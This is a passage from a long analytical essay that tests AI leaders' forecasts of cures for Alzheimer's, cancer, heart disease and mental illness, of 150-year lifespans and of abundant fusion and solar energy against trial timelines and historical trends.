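The simple prevention he hopes would follow is plausible. Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues (2025) studied a shingles vaccination programme in Wales that excluded anyone born before 2 September 1933. People born just before and just after that date were almost identical, except that many in the younger group received the vaccine. Over seven years, vaccination cut new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth. The result covers all forms of dementia, and the study did not establish how the vaccine reduces them, but it suggests that a cheap measure can have a larger effect than planned.

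Biologists have several reasons to doubt that Alzheimer's could be prevented or cured within ten years. Transformer argued that the disease, unlike sickle cell anaemia, has no single molecular culprit, and that researchers can gather the missing data only as fast as people age. They can rarely take tissue from a living brain, and an autopsy shows only the disease's final state. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's, so laboratories use mice with human mutations. *Current Possible Newer Pharmacological Treatment Options for Alzheimer's Disease* (Miziak, Pluta and Czuczwar, 2026) found that promising results before human trials have generally not held up in patients.

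Amodei's argument also depends on Alzheimer's having a cause simple enough to act on. Even with perfect instruments, researchers might find that many small failures add up differently in each patient. Doctors would then need to combine treatments, and each trial of a combination would add years.

AI's contributions to Alzheimer's research so far are modest, although a specialist journal has devoted a collection to the subject, *Leveraging Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026). In 2025 Sheng Zhong's group at the University of California, San Diego, used an AI prediction of a protein's shape to explain how an enzyme called PHGDH might disrupt gene activity in the disease. A molecule that blocks this effect improved memory in mice.

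Delshad Vaghari, Zoe Kourtzi and colleagues at Cambridge used AI to reanalyse a failed trial of the drug lanabecestat. Their program sorted patients by how quickly they were likely to decline, and among those expected to decline slowly, the drug appeared to slow the loss of thinking skills by 46%. Because they did this analysis after the trial had failed, a new trial would have to confirm the finding. Sorting patients in advance could make trials smaller.

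### Preventing, slowing and reversing

The approved drugs slow the disease. Reversing it would mean restoring memory and skills that a patient has lost, which is difficult because the disease kills nerve cells. In 1996, Teresa Gómez-Isla and colleagues found that people with the mildest detectable dementia had already lost about a third of the nerve cells in the entorhinal cortex, a gateway to the brain's memory system. New cells might one day replace the dead ones, but they would not automatically have the old connections that stored the memories. Several treatments have restored memory in mice, including a lithium compound in 2025, but most of these mice lose far fewer nerve cells than patients do.

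Prevention avoids this obstacle, but it requires trials in people who feel well. Three large trials have tested antibodies against plaque or amyloid in volunteers who had amyloid but no symptoms.

| Trial | Drug | Volunteers | Length of treatment and follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | Solanezumab | 1,169, aged 65 to 85 | 240 weeks | No slowing of decline (2023) |
| AHEAD 3-45 | Lecanemab | About 1,400, aged 55 to 80 | 216 weeks | Not before late 2028 |
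| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 | Donanemab | 2,996, aged 55 to 80 | Up to 332 weeks | None by early December 2026 |

The failure of A4 left the question of timing open, because solanezumab binds loose amyloid and does not clear plaques. Lecanemab and donanemab do clear them, so their trials are a fairer test of Tanzi's claim.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* includes about 800 people who joined only for a 12-month safety study, but its main comparison runs until a set number of volunteers have developed impairment, so its end date is uncertain. Jeffrey Cummings, who leads the annual count of Alzheimer's drugs, told BrightFocus (2026) in March that this could happen in 2026 or 2027, and AI Analytics' copy of the registry entry lists November 2027. A very effective drug can lengthen the wait, because fewer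 of the people who take it become impaired.

A much smaller study by Randall Bateman and colleagues (2025) is somewhat encouraging. It followed people whose inherited mutations make Alzheimer's almost certain. Among the 22 who had taken the antibody gantenerumab longest, for about eight years on average, the risk of developing symptoms fell by about half. But the group was tiny, the study no longer had a placebo arm, and inherited Alzheimer's may respond differently from the common kind.

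### Could a blood test shorten the wait?

Blood levels of p-tau217, a form of tau with a phosphate group at one particular position, rise as plaques build up. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) described a test by Roche and Lilly that detects amyloid in people with cognitive impairment. Such tests already speed up trial recruitment, because a blood sample is much cheaper and easier than a brain scan. The TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial used one to find its volunteers.

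Using p-tau217 as a surrogate endpoint would save much more time. Researchers would treat symptom-free people for perhaps 18 months and check whether their p-tau217 levels had fallen, instead of waiting years for some of them to become impaired. But a drug might improve the marker without helping patients, as happened with the heart drugs of the 1980s.

The FDA has already accepted plaque removal as a surrogate endpoint for Alzheimer's, and on that basis gave accelerated approval to aducanumab in 2021 and lecanemab in 2023. The evidence for this surrogate is mixed. *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression* (epocrates, 2025) summarised an analysis that divided 1,582 people in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment. Groups with less amyloid declined more slowly, and amyloid accounted for 87% of the variation between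 groups on the CDR-SB, a dementia rating scale.

Cochrane, by contrast, found no apparent link between removing amyloid and a meaningful benefit. The donanemab figure looks stronger than it is because averaging over about 158 people per group hides most of the variation between individuals. People who reached the lowest levels may also have started with less amyloid and milder disease. Semaglutide improved markers but did not help patients, which is another reason for caution.

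The prevention trials could supply better evidence. If donanemab lowers p-tau217 in healthy volunteers and fewer of them become impaired, regulators will have a reason to trust the test for other plaque-clearing drugs, though less so for a drug that acts on inflammation or blood vessels.

### A timeline from 2027

Suppose scientists, with AI's help, discover the right target for a preventive drug in July 2027. The table follows the first drug aimed at that target, assuming the drug succeeds at every stage with no pause between stages.

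| Step | Ordinary pace | Fastest pace | Fastest pace with p-tau217 as the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to first human dose | 5 years 6 months, to January 2033 | 2 years 6 months, to January 2030 | Same |
| Phase 1 | 1 year, to January 2034 | 6 months, to July 2030 | Same |
| Phase 2 | 3 years, to January 2037 | Combined with phase 3 | Same |
| Phase 3 | 6 years 3 months, to April 2043 | 5 years 2 months, to September 2035 | 2 years 6 months, to January 2033 |
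| Analysis and review | 1 year, to April 2044 | 10 months, to July 2036 | 10 months, to November 2033 |

In the ordinary-pace timeline, the length of the first step comes from the Eli Lilly model of drug discovery, and the length of phase 3 comes from the planned duration of TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3. The estimate for phase 2 includes a year for recruitment, 18 months of treatment, and six months to analyse the results and plan the next trial.

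The fastest schedule starts with Insilico's 18 months from target to candidate and adds a year for animal safety tests and paperwork. It then assumes that the company goes straight from phase 1 into one large trial, as some Covid-19 vaccine makers nearly did. The trial follows volunteers for 216 weeks, as AHEAD 3-45 does. Recruitment takes one year, which is optimistic because AHEAD needed about four. Approval would come four months before the end of Amodei's decade.

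In the last column, researchers treat people for 18 months and measure their blood. This saves 32 months, but regulators would have to accept the blood test for a new kind of drug by the time the trial begins in 2030. The comparable effort for bone density in osteoporosis took 12 years.

Researchers could also skip discovery and phase 1 if a drug approved for another condition already acts on the target. A prevention trial that began in January 2028 and ran at the fastest pace would end in March 2033, and the drug could be approved by January 2034. More than a third of the drugs in Alzheimer's trials are existing medicines of this kind, as semaglutide was.

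### What a ten-year success would require

Even the fastest timeline for a new drug leaves no time for a second attempt, so the target must be correct and the first molecule must work. Competition would improve the odds only if companies pursued different ideas, because ten drugs aimed at the same wrong target would all fail.

The drug must also be much safer than today's antibodies. Many people with plaques never develop symptoms, and they would take a preventive drug too. Few healthy people would accept a 12% to 24% risk of brain swelling, even though most cases are mild. Someone must also pay for a trial of several thousand people based on early results, without the usual phase 2 trial.

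All this would produce an approved preventive drug, but Alzheimer's would still be far from eliminated. Many patients live four to eight years after diagnosis, and some live twenty, so even if nobody developed the disease after 2036, many people would still have it in the early 2040s. If the drug worked only early in the silent phase, there would also be new cases among people who were already past that point when it arrived.

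Few public forecasts single out Alzheimer's. Topol and Ricks replied to Amodei about all four of his disease groups together. But governments have set deadlines for the disease. In 2012 the United States adopted a national plan to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025, and in 2013 the G8 group of large economies set the same date for finding a cure for dementia or a treatment that changes its course. Lecanemab arguably met the less ambitious part of the G8's goal in 2023, but at the end of 2025 doctors had no drug that could prevent Alzheimer's.

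## Is the promise as strong for cancer, heart disease, mental illness and ageing?

The promise is strongest for heart disease, because doctors already know its main causes and have cheap drugs that work. Cancer deaths will probably keep falling, but the record gives no reason to expect a 95% cut within a decade. Trials of drugs for mental illness take only weeks, but researchers don't know what the drugs should act on. The forecast that people will live to 150 has the weakest support.

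### Cancer

In 2024, Amodei forecast at least 95% fewer cancer deaths and new cases. He started from the trend in cancer death rates, which had fallen about 2% a year for decades, and concluded that human scientists were already on course to eliminate most cancer this century.

If the rate falls 2% every year, the share left after t years is 0.98^t. After 100 years that is about 0.13, a fall of 87%. This counts as "most", but his target of a 95% fall would take about 148 years, so compressing a century of progress into a decade would still miss it.

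The actual trend is slower. *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly count by Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues (2026), found that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell 1.0% a year from 1991 to 2001 and 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2023. The rate is falling faster in some places. *Cancer mortality predictions for 2026 in selected Asian countries and Australia* predicts that the rate among South Korean men will be 20.5% lower in 2026 than in 2020–2022, a fall of about 4.5% a year.

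| Yearly fall in the death rate | Example | Fall after 50 years | Fall after 100 years | Years to a 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | United States since 2001 | 53% | 78% | 198 |
| 2% | Amodei's figure | 64% | 87% | 148 |
| 4.5% | South Korean men, predicted | 90% | 99% | 65 |
| 5.9% | US melanoma, 2013–2017 | 95% | Over 99% | 49 |

Much of the American fall in cancer deaths came from a decline in smoking, which AI research cannot speed up. The National Cancer Institute's *Overall Cancer Statistics* credits most of the progress against lung cancer to less smoking, which prevented an estimated 3.9 million lung cancer deaths between 1970 and 2022. New cases show no downward trend to extrapolate. Siegel and colleagues found that the rate of diagnosis rose 0.2% a year from 2012 to 2022, partly because doctors look harder.

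Melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, gives an idea of how much a breakthrough can lower a death rate. The rate had been flat for 25 years when new drugs arrived, some of which free the immune system to attack tumours. It then fell 5.9% a year for four years and 1.2% a year after that, for a total fall of about 27% over the decade. The death rate for all cancers together would have to drop 26% every year to fall 95% in ten years.

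A new melanoma treatment is the best recent evidence on Amodei's side, since he expects AI to make treatments tailored to each tumour's genes affordable. Scientists read the DNA of a patient's tumour, software picks up to 34 mutations that the immune system might recognise, and Moderna makes an mRNA vaccine that carries them. AJMC's *Moderna, Merck mRNA Cancer Vaccine Succeeds in Late-Stage Trial* (2026) described a phase 3 trial of 1,137 patients who had undergone surgery to remove their tumours. Two-thirds received the vaccine with a standard immune drug, and the rest received the drug alone. Hurt (2026) reported in October that the vaccine nearly halved the risk of recurrence and death.

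The vaccine worked at every stage, but it took seven years to get from the start of phase 2 in 2019 to the phase 3 result because doctors had to wait to see whose cancer came back. In *Personalized mRNA Vaccine Plus KEYTRUDA Maintains Strong Melanoma Outcomes*, Putti gives a median follow-up of more than five years for the 157 patients in the phase 2 trial. Trials in healthy people take even longer. Usha Menon and colleagues tested ovarian cancer screening in a trial of about 200,000 British women. Screening found more tumours early, but after 16 years it had not reduced deaths. Amodei hopes to stop cancers in their infancy, but a drug for that purpose would need similar trials.

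### Is intelligence what cancer research lacks?

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that cancer research already has an oversupply of brilliant scientists. She writes that, by some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, without a matching rise in cures.

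She blames several other obstacles. Nobody can calculate how a human body will behave, so researchers must measure it, and the existing measurements are poor. Hospitals designed their health records for billing. Up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and 97% of cures in mice fail in people. Each disease develops at its own pace. "You cannot speed up a pregnancy with more engineers," she writes. Companies also avoid unprofitable drugs. In 2020 researchers announced halicin, an antibiotic they had found with AI, but patients still can't get it, which Javorsky attributes to the poor market for antibiotics. She would fund narrow AI tools, a national collection of cancer data and a faster approval track for cancer drugs.

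Her evidence that progress has stalled is weak. She describes cancer mortality as largely flat, but the US rate has fallen 34% since 1991, and five-year survival for cancer that has spread to distant organs rose from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35% in 2015–2021. The rapid doubling of medical knowledge also doesn't show that science has enough intelligence. It could equally mean that people publish more than anyone can read, a problem AI could help with. Two of her own priorities, better laboratory models and reliable early markers of benefit, are the kind of research problems Amodei would give to AI.

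Her point about time is much stronger, as the melanoma vaccine illustrates. On data, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The World Economic Forum (2026) published an account of one attempt to fill the data gap, a shared immunotherapy dataset in a standard format, to which the participating scientists have promised to contribute their early findings. Such projects need money and cooperation more than brilliance, but AI will be more useful once they exist.

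The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Fortune (2025) that AI would probably match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. For tumours that no current treatment can stop, doctors would need to design drugs for each patient in real time, and he would bet against that happening by then.

Some cancer deaths could be prevented without new treatments. The model *Shooting for the Moon* projects about 133,400 cancer deaths in Canada in 2050. Eliminating known risks such as smoking, inactivity and poor diet could prevent about 30% of them.

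### Heart disease

Most heart attacks begin with fatty plaques that build up in the arteries over decades. In 2004 Salim Yusuf and colleagues compared about 15,000 people in 52 countries who had had a first heart attack with similar people who had not. Nine factors, including smoking, cholesterol, high blood pressure and diabetes, accounted for at least 90% of the risk. Doctors can treat several of these with pills that cost pennies a day.

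Amodei is right that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half, and he has some reason to think it is an easier problem than cancer. But progress has slowed. According to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*, deaths from blocked heart arteries among American men fell 4.4% a year from 1999 to 2011 and about 2.0% a year from 2012 to 2024. Companies introduced powerful new cholesterol drugs in the second period, so a lack of good medicines is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Rising obesity and diabetes are likelier causes.

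Many patients don't take the drugs that already exist. In a 2011 study of about 154,000 adults in 17 countries, Yusuf and colleagues found that only about 15% of those who had had heart disease or a stroke took a statin, the standard cholesterol drug. In the poorest countries, 80% of these patients took none of the four recommended types of medicine. The World Health Organization estimates that only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control.

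The 2022 SECURE trial tested a way to use old drugs better. Researchers gave about half of 2,499 heart attack survivors a single pill that combined three standard medicines, and the others received their usual care. After about three years, 9.5% of the first group had died of heart disease or had another serious event, compared with 12.7% of the second. The pill contained no new drugs, but patients took it more reliably.

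New science could also solve the problem of missed pills. Verve Therapeutics has tested a single infusion that edits a gene in the liver, and in an early trial the highest dose cut "bad" cholesterol by about half. If the effect lasts for life and the treatment is safe, patients would not need to remember a daily statin. AI could plausibly improve such gene editors.

Proving that new drugs prevent heart attacks would still take large trials. A trial of semaglutide in people with heart disease enrolled 17,604 and followed them for about 40 months to show a 20% reduction in serious cardiovascular events. A drug now in early trials could pass a trial like that within Amodei's decade, but one that nobody has designed yet would need record speed at almost every step.

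Making heart disease a "relic" is harder than reducing deaths from it. People who are 60 today have had plaques growing in their arteries for decades, and many heart attack survivors live with damaged hearts. Preventing the disease would mean treating people from early adulthood, and those people would not reach the age when most heart attacks happen until the 2050s or later.

### Mental illness

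Time is a much smaller problem in psychiatry. A standard antidepressant trial lasts about eight weeks, so researchers could fit many rounds of testing into a decade. They struggle because they don't understand the illnesses they treat.

Doctors diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of pleasure. That rule allows 227 combinations, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. No blood test or brain scan confirms the diagnosis, and trials measure improvement with questionnaires and interviews. A trial may therefore include patients with several different illnesses that need different drugs, and a drug that works well for one of those illnesses would look mediocre overall.

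Antidepressants have modest effects on average. In 2018 Andrea Cipriani and colleagues combined 522 trials with 116,477 participants and found that all 21 antidepressants they studied beat placebo, with an average effect size of about 0.3. By the formula for trial size, a trial needs about 180 patients per arm to detect an effect of that size.

Decades of biological research have not yet improved outcomes in mental illness much. Thomas Insel, who led the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, later said that about $20 billion of research under him had not "moved the needle" on suicide or recovery. Genetic studies have since linked 287 regions of the genome to schizophrenia, most with tiny effects, so there is no single faulty gene to correct.

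Chance discoveries have often been more productive. In the 1990s Eli Lilly tested xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease, and researchers noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations and delusions. The drug had bad side effects, which another company later reduced by adding a second medicine. In 2024 the FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia, the first drug for the illness in decades to work in a new way. One main trial lasted five weeks and had 252 participants, but approval came more than 25 years after the first clue.

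Amodei expects AI to change this through better drugs, finer tools for recording and altering brain circuits, better theories, and help with changing behaviour. He also thinks that what researchers learn about artificial neural networks will help explain brains, and mentions a computational mechanism that they found first in AI systems and later in mice. His hope is reasonable, but many of the most precise tools require surgery and genetic changes to nerve cells, which limits their use in people.

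Behavioural help could arrive sooner. Researchers at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in a 2025 trial with 210 adults. Symptoms fell by about half among participants with depression. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot works as well as a human therapist, or how much of the benefit came from receiving attention.

A treatment can also control an illness without curing it. In a British trial of 478 people who felt well after long-term antidepressant use, 39% of those who stayed on their medicine relapsed within a year, as did 56% of those who came off it. To claim a cure, researchers would have to show that patients stay well after treatment stops, which takes years rather than weeks. Even so, these trials would fit more easily into a decade than Alzheimer's prevention trials.

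### Living to 150

Amodei again extrapolates from a past trend in his argument about ageing. He writes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling in the "compressed 21st century" would bring it to 150. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reported that he repeated the idea at Davos, reasoning that if doubling would otherwise take 100 years, it might take five to ten with AI.

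The second doubling would add 75 years to life expectancy, compared with the 35 added by the first in the 20th century. Another 35 years would bring life expectancy to only 110.

Much of that gain also came from saving children. Suppose a fifth of children die at about age one and everyone else lives to 59 on average. Life expectancy at birth is then about 47, as it was in the United States in 1900. Preventing the childhood deaths raises it to 59 without making any adult live longer. In reality, adults did live longer, but they gained fewer years than the rise in life expectancy at birth suggests. An American who reached 65 in 1900 could expect about 12 more years, and one who reached 65 in 2000 about 18.

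Few children now die in rich countries, so further gains in life expectancy must come from older people, and these gains are small. After about age 30, a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. Adding 70 years would take about nine halvings, which would bring the risk to about 1/500 of today's. US government life tables imply that ending all cancer deaths would add only about three years, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else.

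S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues tested the trend in a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990, and in the longest-lived populations they averaged about six and a half years over the period. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100, and concluded that radical life extension this century is implausible unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

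People who expect much longer lives have two good answers. First, forecasters have announced limits before and been wrong. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy had risen about 2.5 years a decade since 1840, passing one supposed ceiling after another. Second, past death rates don't reflect the effects of drugs that don't exist yet. Steven Austad, a biologist who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone then alive would reach 150, expects such drugs to work. Olshansky makes an exception for slowed ageing, and Amodei is proposing treatments that would slow it.

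The case for longer lives depends on evidence that ageing can be slowed in people. Amodei points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. A 50% increase in US life expectancy, now about 79, would raise it to about 119. Results in small animals may not carry over to people. Eating much less can lengthen rodents' lives by up to 40%, but two monkey studies that lasted more than 20 years gave conflicting results.

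Human trials take the longest. Nir Barzilai and colleagues designed one to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. It would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, and would not measure maximum lifespan. Amodei thinks the most useful advance would be a marker of ageing that a drug could improve only by also improving health. Direct proof that people can live to 150 would come much later, since someone who is 115 today could not reach that age before 2061.

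## Could AI make energy abundant?

Solar panels and batteries will probably keep making electricity cheaper to generate, and their long fall in price owes very little to AI. Fusion could add to the supply, but its supporters have been promising it for seventy years, and AI has so far helped with only part of the work of developing it. Households would still pay for the wires that deliver electricity even if power stations cost nothing.

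### Five routes to cheap energy

The only route Altman describes to "wildly abundant" energy is robots that run the whole chain from the mine to the factory. Hassabis puts more hope in science. In a December 2025 podcast transcribed by Versolexis, he called fusion the "holy grail" and said that solar power, which uses "the fusion reactor in the sky", was also very promising. He thinks of energy as a "root node", a problem whose solution would help solve many others, such as access to water.

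Between them, the two men suggest five ways AI might help. It could design and control fusion reactors, find new materials, make solar panels and batteries cheaper, run electricity grids better, or direct robots that build power plants. The robots matter far beyond energy, since they would have to expand industry as a whole. A weakness of the materials route is that AI has predicted many more compounds than anyone has made, let alone used.

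Altman's essay ends by saying that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". The phrase "too cheap to meter" comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity that cheap at home. Historians disagree about whether he meant fission, which powers today's nuclear plants, or the secret fusion research his commission was funding. In the same sentence he predicted an end to famine and much longer lives as medicine conquered disease, much as AI executives do today.

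Fission fuel turned out to be cheap, but the plants were expensive. The two reactors that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and were seven years late. Fuel makes up a small share of the cost of nuclear electricity, so even free uranium would make the electricity only slightly cheaper. Fusion fuel would be cheap too, and the price of fusion electricity would likewise depend on what the plants cost to build.

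### What a fusion reactor must achieve

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The easiest reaction uses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which combine into helium and release a fast neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Many projects use a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets that keep the plasma off the walls.

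As Wurzel and Hsu explain in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), the energy a plasma yields depends on its density n, its temperature T and its confinement time τ, which is roughly how long it holds its heat. For a deuterium and tritium plasma to stay hot without outside heating, the product of the three must reach about:

n · T · τ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

One keV corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees. A plasma at 15 keV with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, which is about 250,000 times thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for two seconds.

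Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion energy a plasma releases divided by the energy used to heat it. In August 2026, Shankland wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only the National Ignition Facility in California had passed breakeven (Q = 1). In December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

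A power plant therefore needs a Q well above 1. Suppose its heating system delivers half of the electricity it uses to the plasma, and its turbines turn 40% of the heat from the plasma into electricity. For every megawatt of heating delivered, the plant uses 2 megawatts of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts, so it breaks even at Q = 4. At Q = 10 it generates 4.4 megawatts and can sell at most 55% of that, while at Q = 25 it can sell about 80% of its output.

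Wurzel and Hsu stress that their criterion is only one of many equally important factors in a plant's viability. Fuel is another. A plant that produced a gigawatt of fusion heat all year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to breed its own tritium by letting neutrons strike lithium around the chamber, which nobody has done at the scale of a power plant. The neutrons also weaken the metal walls, and engineers have to expose samples for months or years to learn how long a wall lasts.

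### What AI control has shown

Operators must adjust a tokamak's magnets thousands of times a second to hold the plasma in shape. They usually use separate controllers that engineers redesign for each new shape. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced these with one neural network, as Degrave, Felici and colleagues reported in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022).

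Degrave and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score, inside a simulation of the Swiss TCV tokamak, whose chamber is 1.5 metres high. They then ran it on the real machine without further tuning. A conventional controller started each plasma, then the network took over and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In a test of basic manoeuvres, its typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 centimetres, well inside the team's 2-centimetre goal. It also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds. The team thought existing methods could probably have done this too, but only with a lot of work. With the network, they only had to change the starting conditions and the score.

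A plasma can also collapse suddenly, which physicists call a disruption, and a few disruptions could permanently damage a large reactor. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an AI to prevent tearing instability, the most common cause of disruptions, on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. The AI adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk of an instability below a limit. With limits of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma survived to the end of the planned run. With the most cautious limit, 0.2, it failed after about five and a half seconds, because the AI had already cut the heating to the lowest level allowed and could not respond when the risk rose. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

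The technique has spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists work on seven tokamaks, some of it in simulation. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to plan safer ways of shutting a plasma down in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*. Starting a plasma up is harder. In Adishchev and colleagues' simulations of a Chinese tokamak, the controller formed the right shape in 86% of 1,024 tests but held it to the end in only 58%. In the tests with the strongest currents, it held the shape to the end in 28%. Adishchev and colleagues suspect that some of those targets were physically impossible.

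Google DeepMind now works with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018 and is building a tokamak called SPARC. According to Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025), CFS can use DeepMind's simulator to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC starts. The partners are also looking for the settings that yield the most energy, and for ways to sweep the exhaust heat along the wall so that no spot overheats. Commercial Fusion pointed out that DeepMind's role concerns modelling and operation and doesn't alter SPARC's core design. It added that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in CFS and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from its first power plant.

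These gains are real, but they come in a part of fusion research where simulators are good and each experiment lasts seconds. They do much less to speed up the slow parts, such as manufacturing magnets, assembling the machine and testing walls. If a tokamak takes five years to build and two years of experiments to reach its goal, an AI that halves the time spent on experiments cuts the total from seven years to six.

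A more capable AI might design a reactor that is quicker to build. Computers already helped design one in the 1980s, when German physicists used supercomputers to work out the twisted magnetic field of Wendelstein 7-X. It is a stellarator, a type of reactor less prone to disruptions than a tokamak. The machine produced its first plasma in December 2015, so the calculation took only a small part of the time needed to get it running.

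### Where the leading projects stand

CFS has the strongest case among the private companies because of its magnets, which reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France. If the plasma's pressure rises in proportion to the pressure of the magnetic field, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field, so CFS's SPARC tokamak could produce about 28 times as much power as ITER from the same volume. The stronger field comes from a superconductor that physicists discovered in 1987. CFS proved its first large magnet in 2021, and much of the 34 years in between went into learning to make the brittle compound into long, strong tape. That delay is a reason for caution about materials that AI has only just predicted.

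CFS once planned to switch SPARC on in 2025. By October 2025, the company expected it to be fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). Shankland, who works for CFS, wrote in August 2026 that it would start "in coming months". Its designers aim for a Q above 10. SPARC won't generate electricity, but its successor, ARC, a plant in Virginia, should deliver about 400 megawatts in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). CFS published its design calculations for ARC in June, but Gibney (2026) reported in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that some researchers want results from a working reactor before they trust the calculations.

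Helion, a company that Altman backs, wants to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water for a turbine. It had planned for its first 50-megawatt plant to produce power by 2028. In September, Neuhauser reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) that the company was quietly hedging on the date. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) reported a new goal of full power by the end of 2030.

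ITER is much bigger and slower. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported that engineers had lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core into place in late November, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. They had installed the sixth almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). But ITER's start date has been pushed back. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) cites a 2011 source that put it in 2026 and a 2018 source that put it in 2035. Under the plan adopted in 2024, ITER is due to first burn deuterium and tritium in 2039.

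Delays like this are normal in fusion. The 1960 forecast in the table comes from *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021), and Manheimer (2024) collected the company promises in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Physicist Homi Bhabha: a method for controlled fusion within two decades | Breakeven in 2022, with lasers |
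| 1960 | About 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years | None by 2026 |
| 2011 | ITER starts in 2026 | Now 2039 with full fuel |
| 2014 | Lockheed: a prototype in five years, commercial use within ten | Neither |
| About 2014 | Helion: breakeven by 2017 | Not reached by August 2026 |
| By 2019 | Tri Alpha, now TAE: a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | None by 2026 |

People who work on fusion often blame its slow progress on a lack of money. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* argues that spending $30 billion a year from 1980 would probably have brought fusion power by the turn of the century. Gibney puts private investment over the past decade at almost $10 billion, a third of what that plan would have spent in a single year. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), which charts forecasts made between 1986 and 2025, instead attributes the slow progress to inertia around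 ITER. Manheimer thinks the obstacles are simply too great and predicts that all the private companies will fail. His prediction seems too confident, because the new magnets work and SPARC should soon provide a direct test. But even if that test succeeds, tritium breeding, wall damage and cost would still have to be resolved during the 2030s, when Altman expects abundance.

*Too cheap to meter?* (2026) collects published cost estimates for fusion designs that nobody has built. One estimate put a 1,000-megawatt tokamak at about $3.3 billion in 1992 dollars, or about $7.5 billion today, even after builders had learned from earlier copies. If the plant ran 80% of the time and investors wanted 7% a year for 40 years, construction alone would add about 8 cents to each kilowatt-hour. A much more optimistic 2020 estimate for other designs works out at about 3 cents. Large American power plants usually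 sell electricity for about 4 or 5 cents, so fusion might compete with them, but it would hardly make electricity almost free.

### Solar power and its learning rate

Solar power has a far better record. Its cost has fallen by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time the world has doubled the total capacity it has ever installed. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost after n doublings is the starting cost multiplied by 0.8ⁿ. Three doublings, or eight times as much capacity, roughly halve the cost. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much capacity, cut it by 89%.

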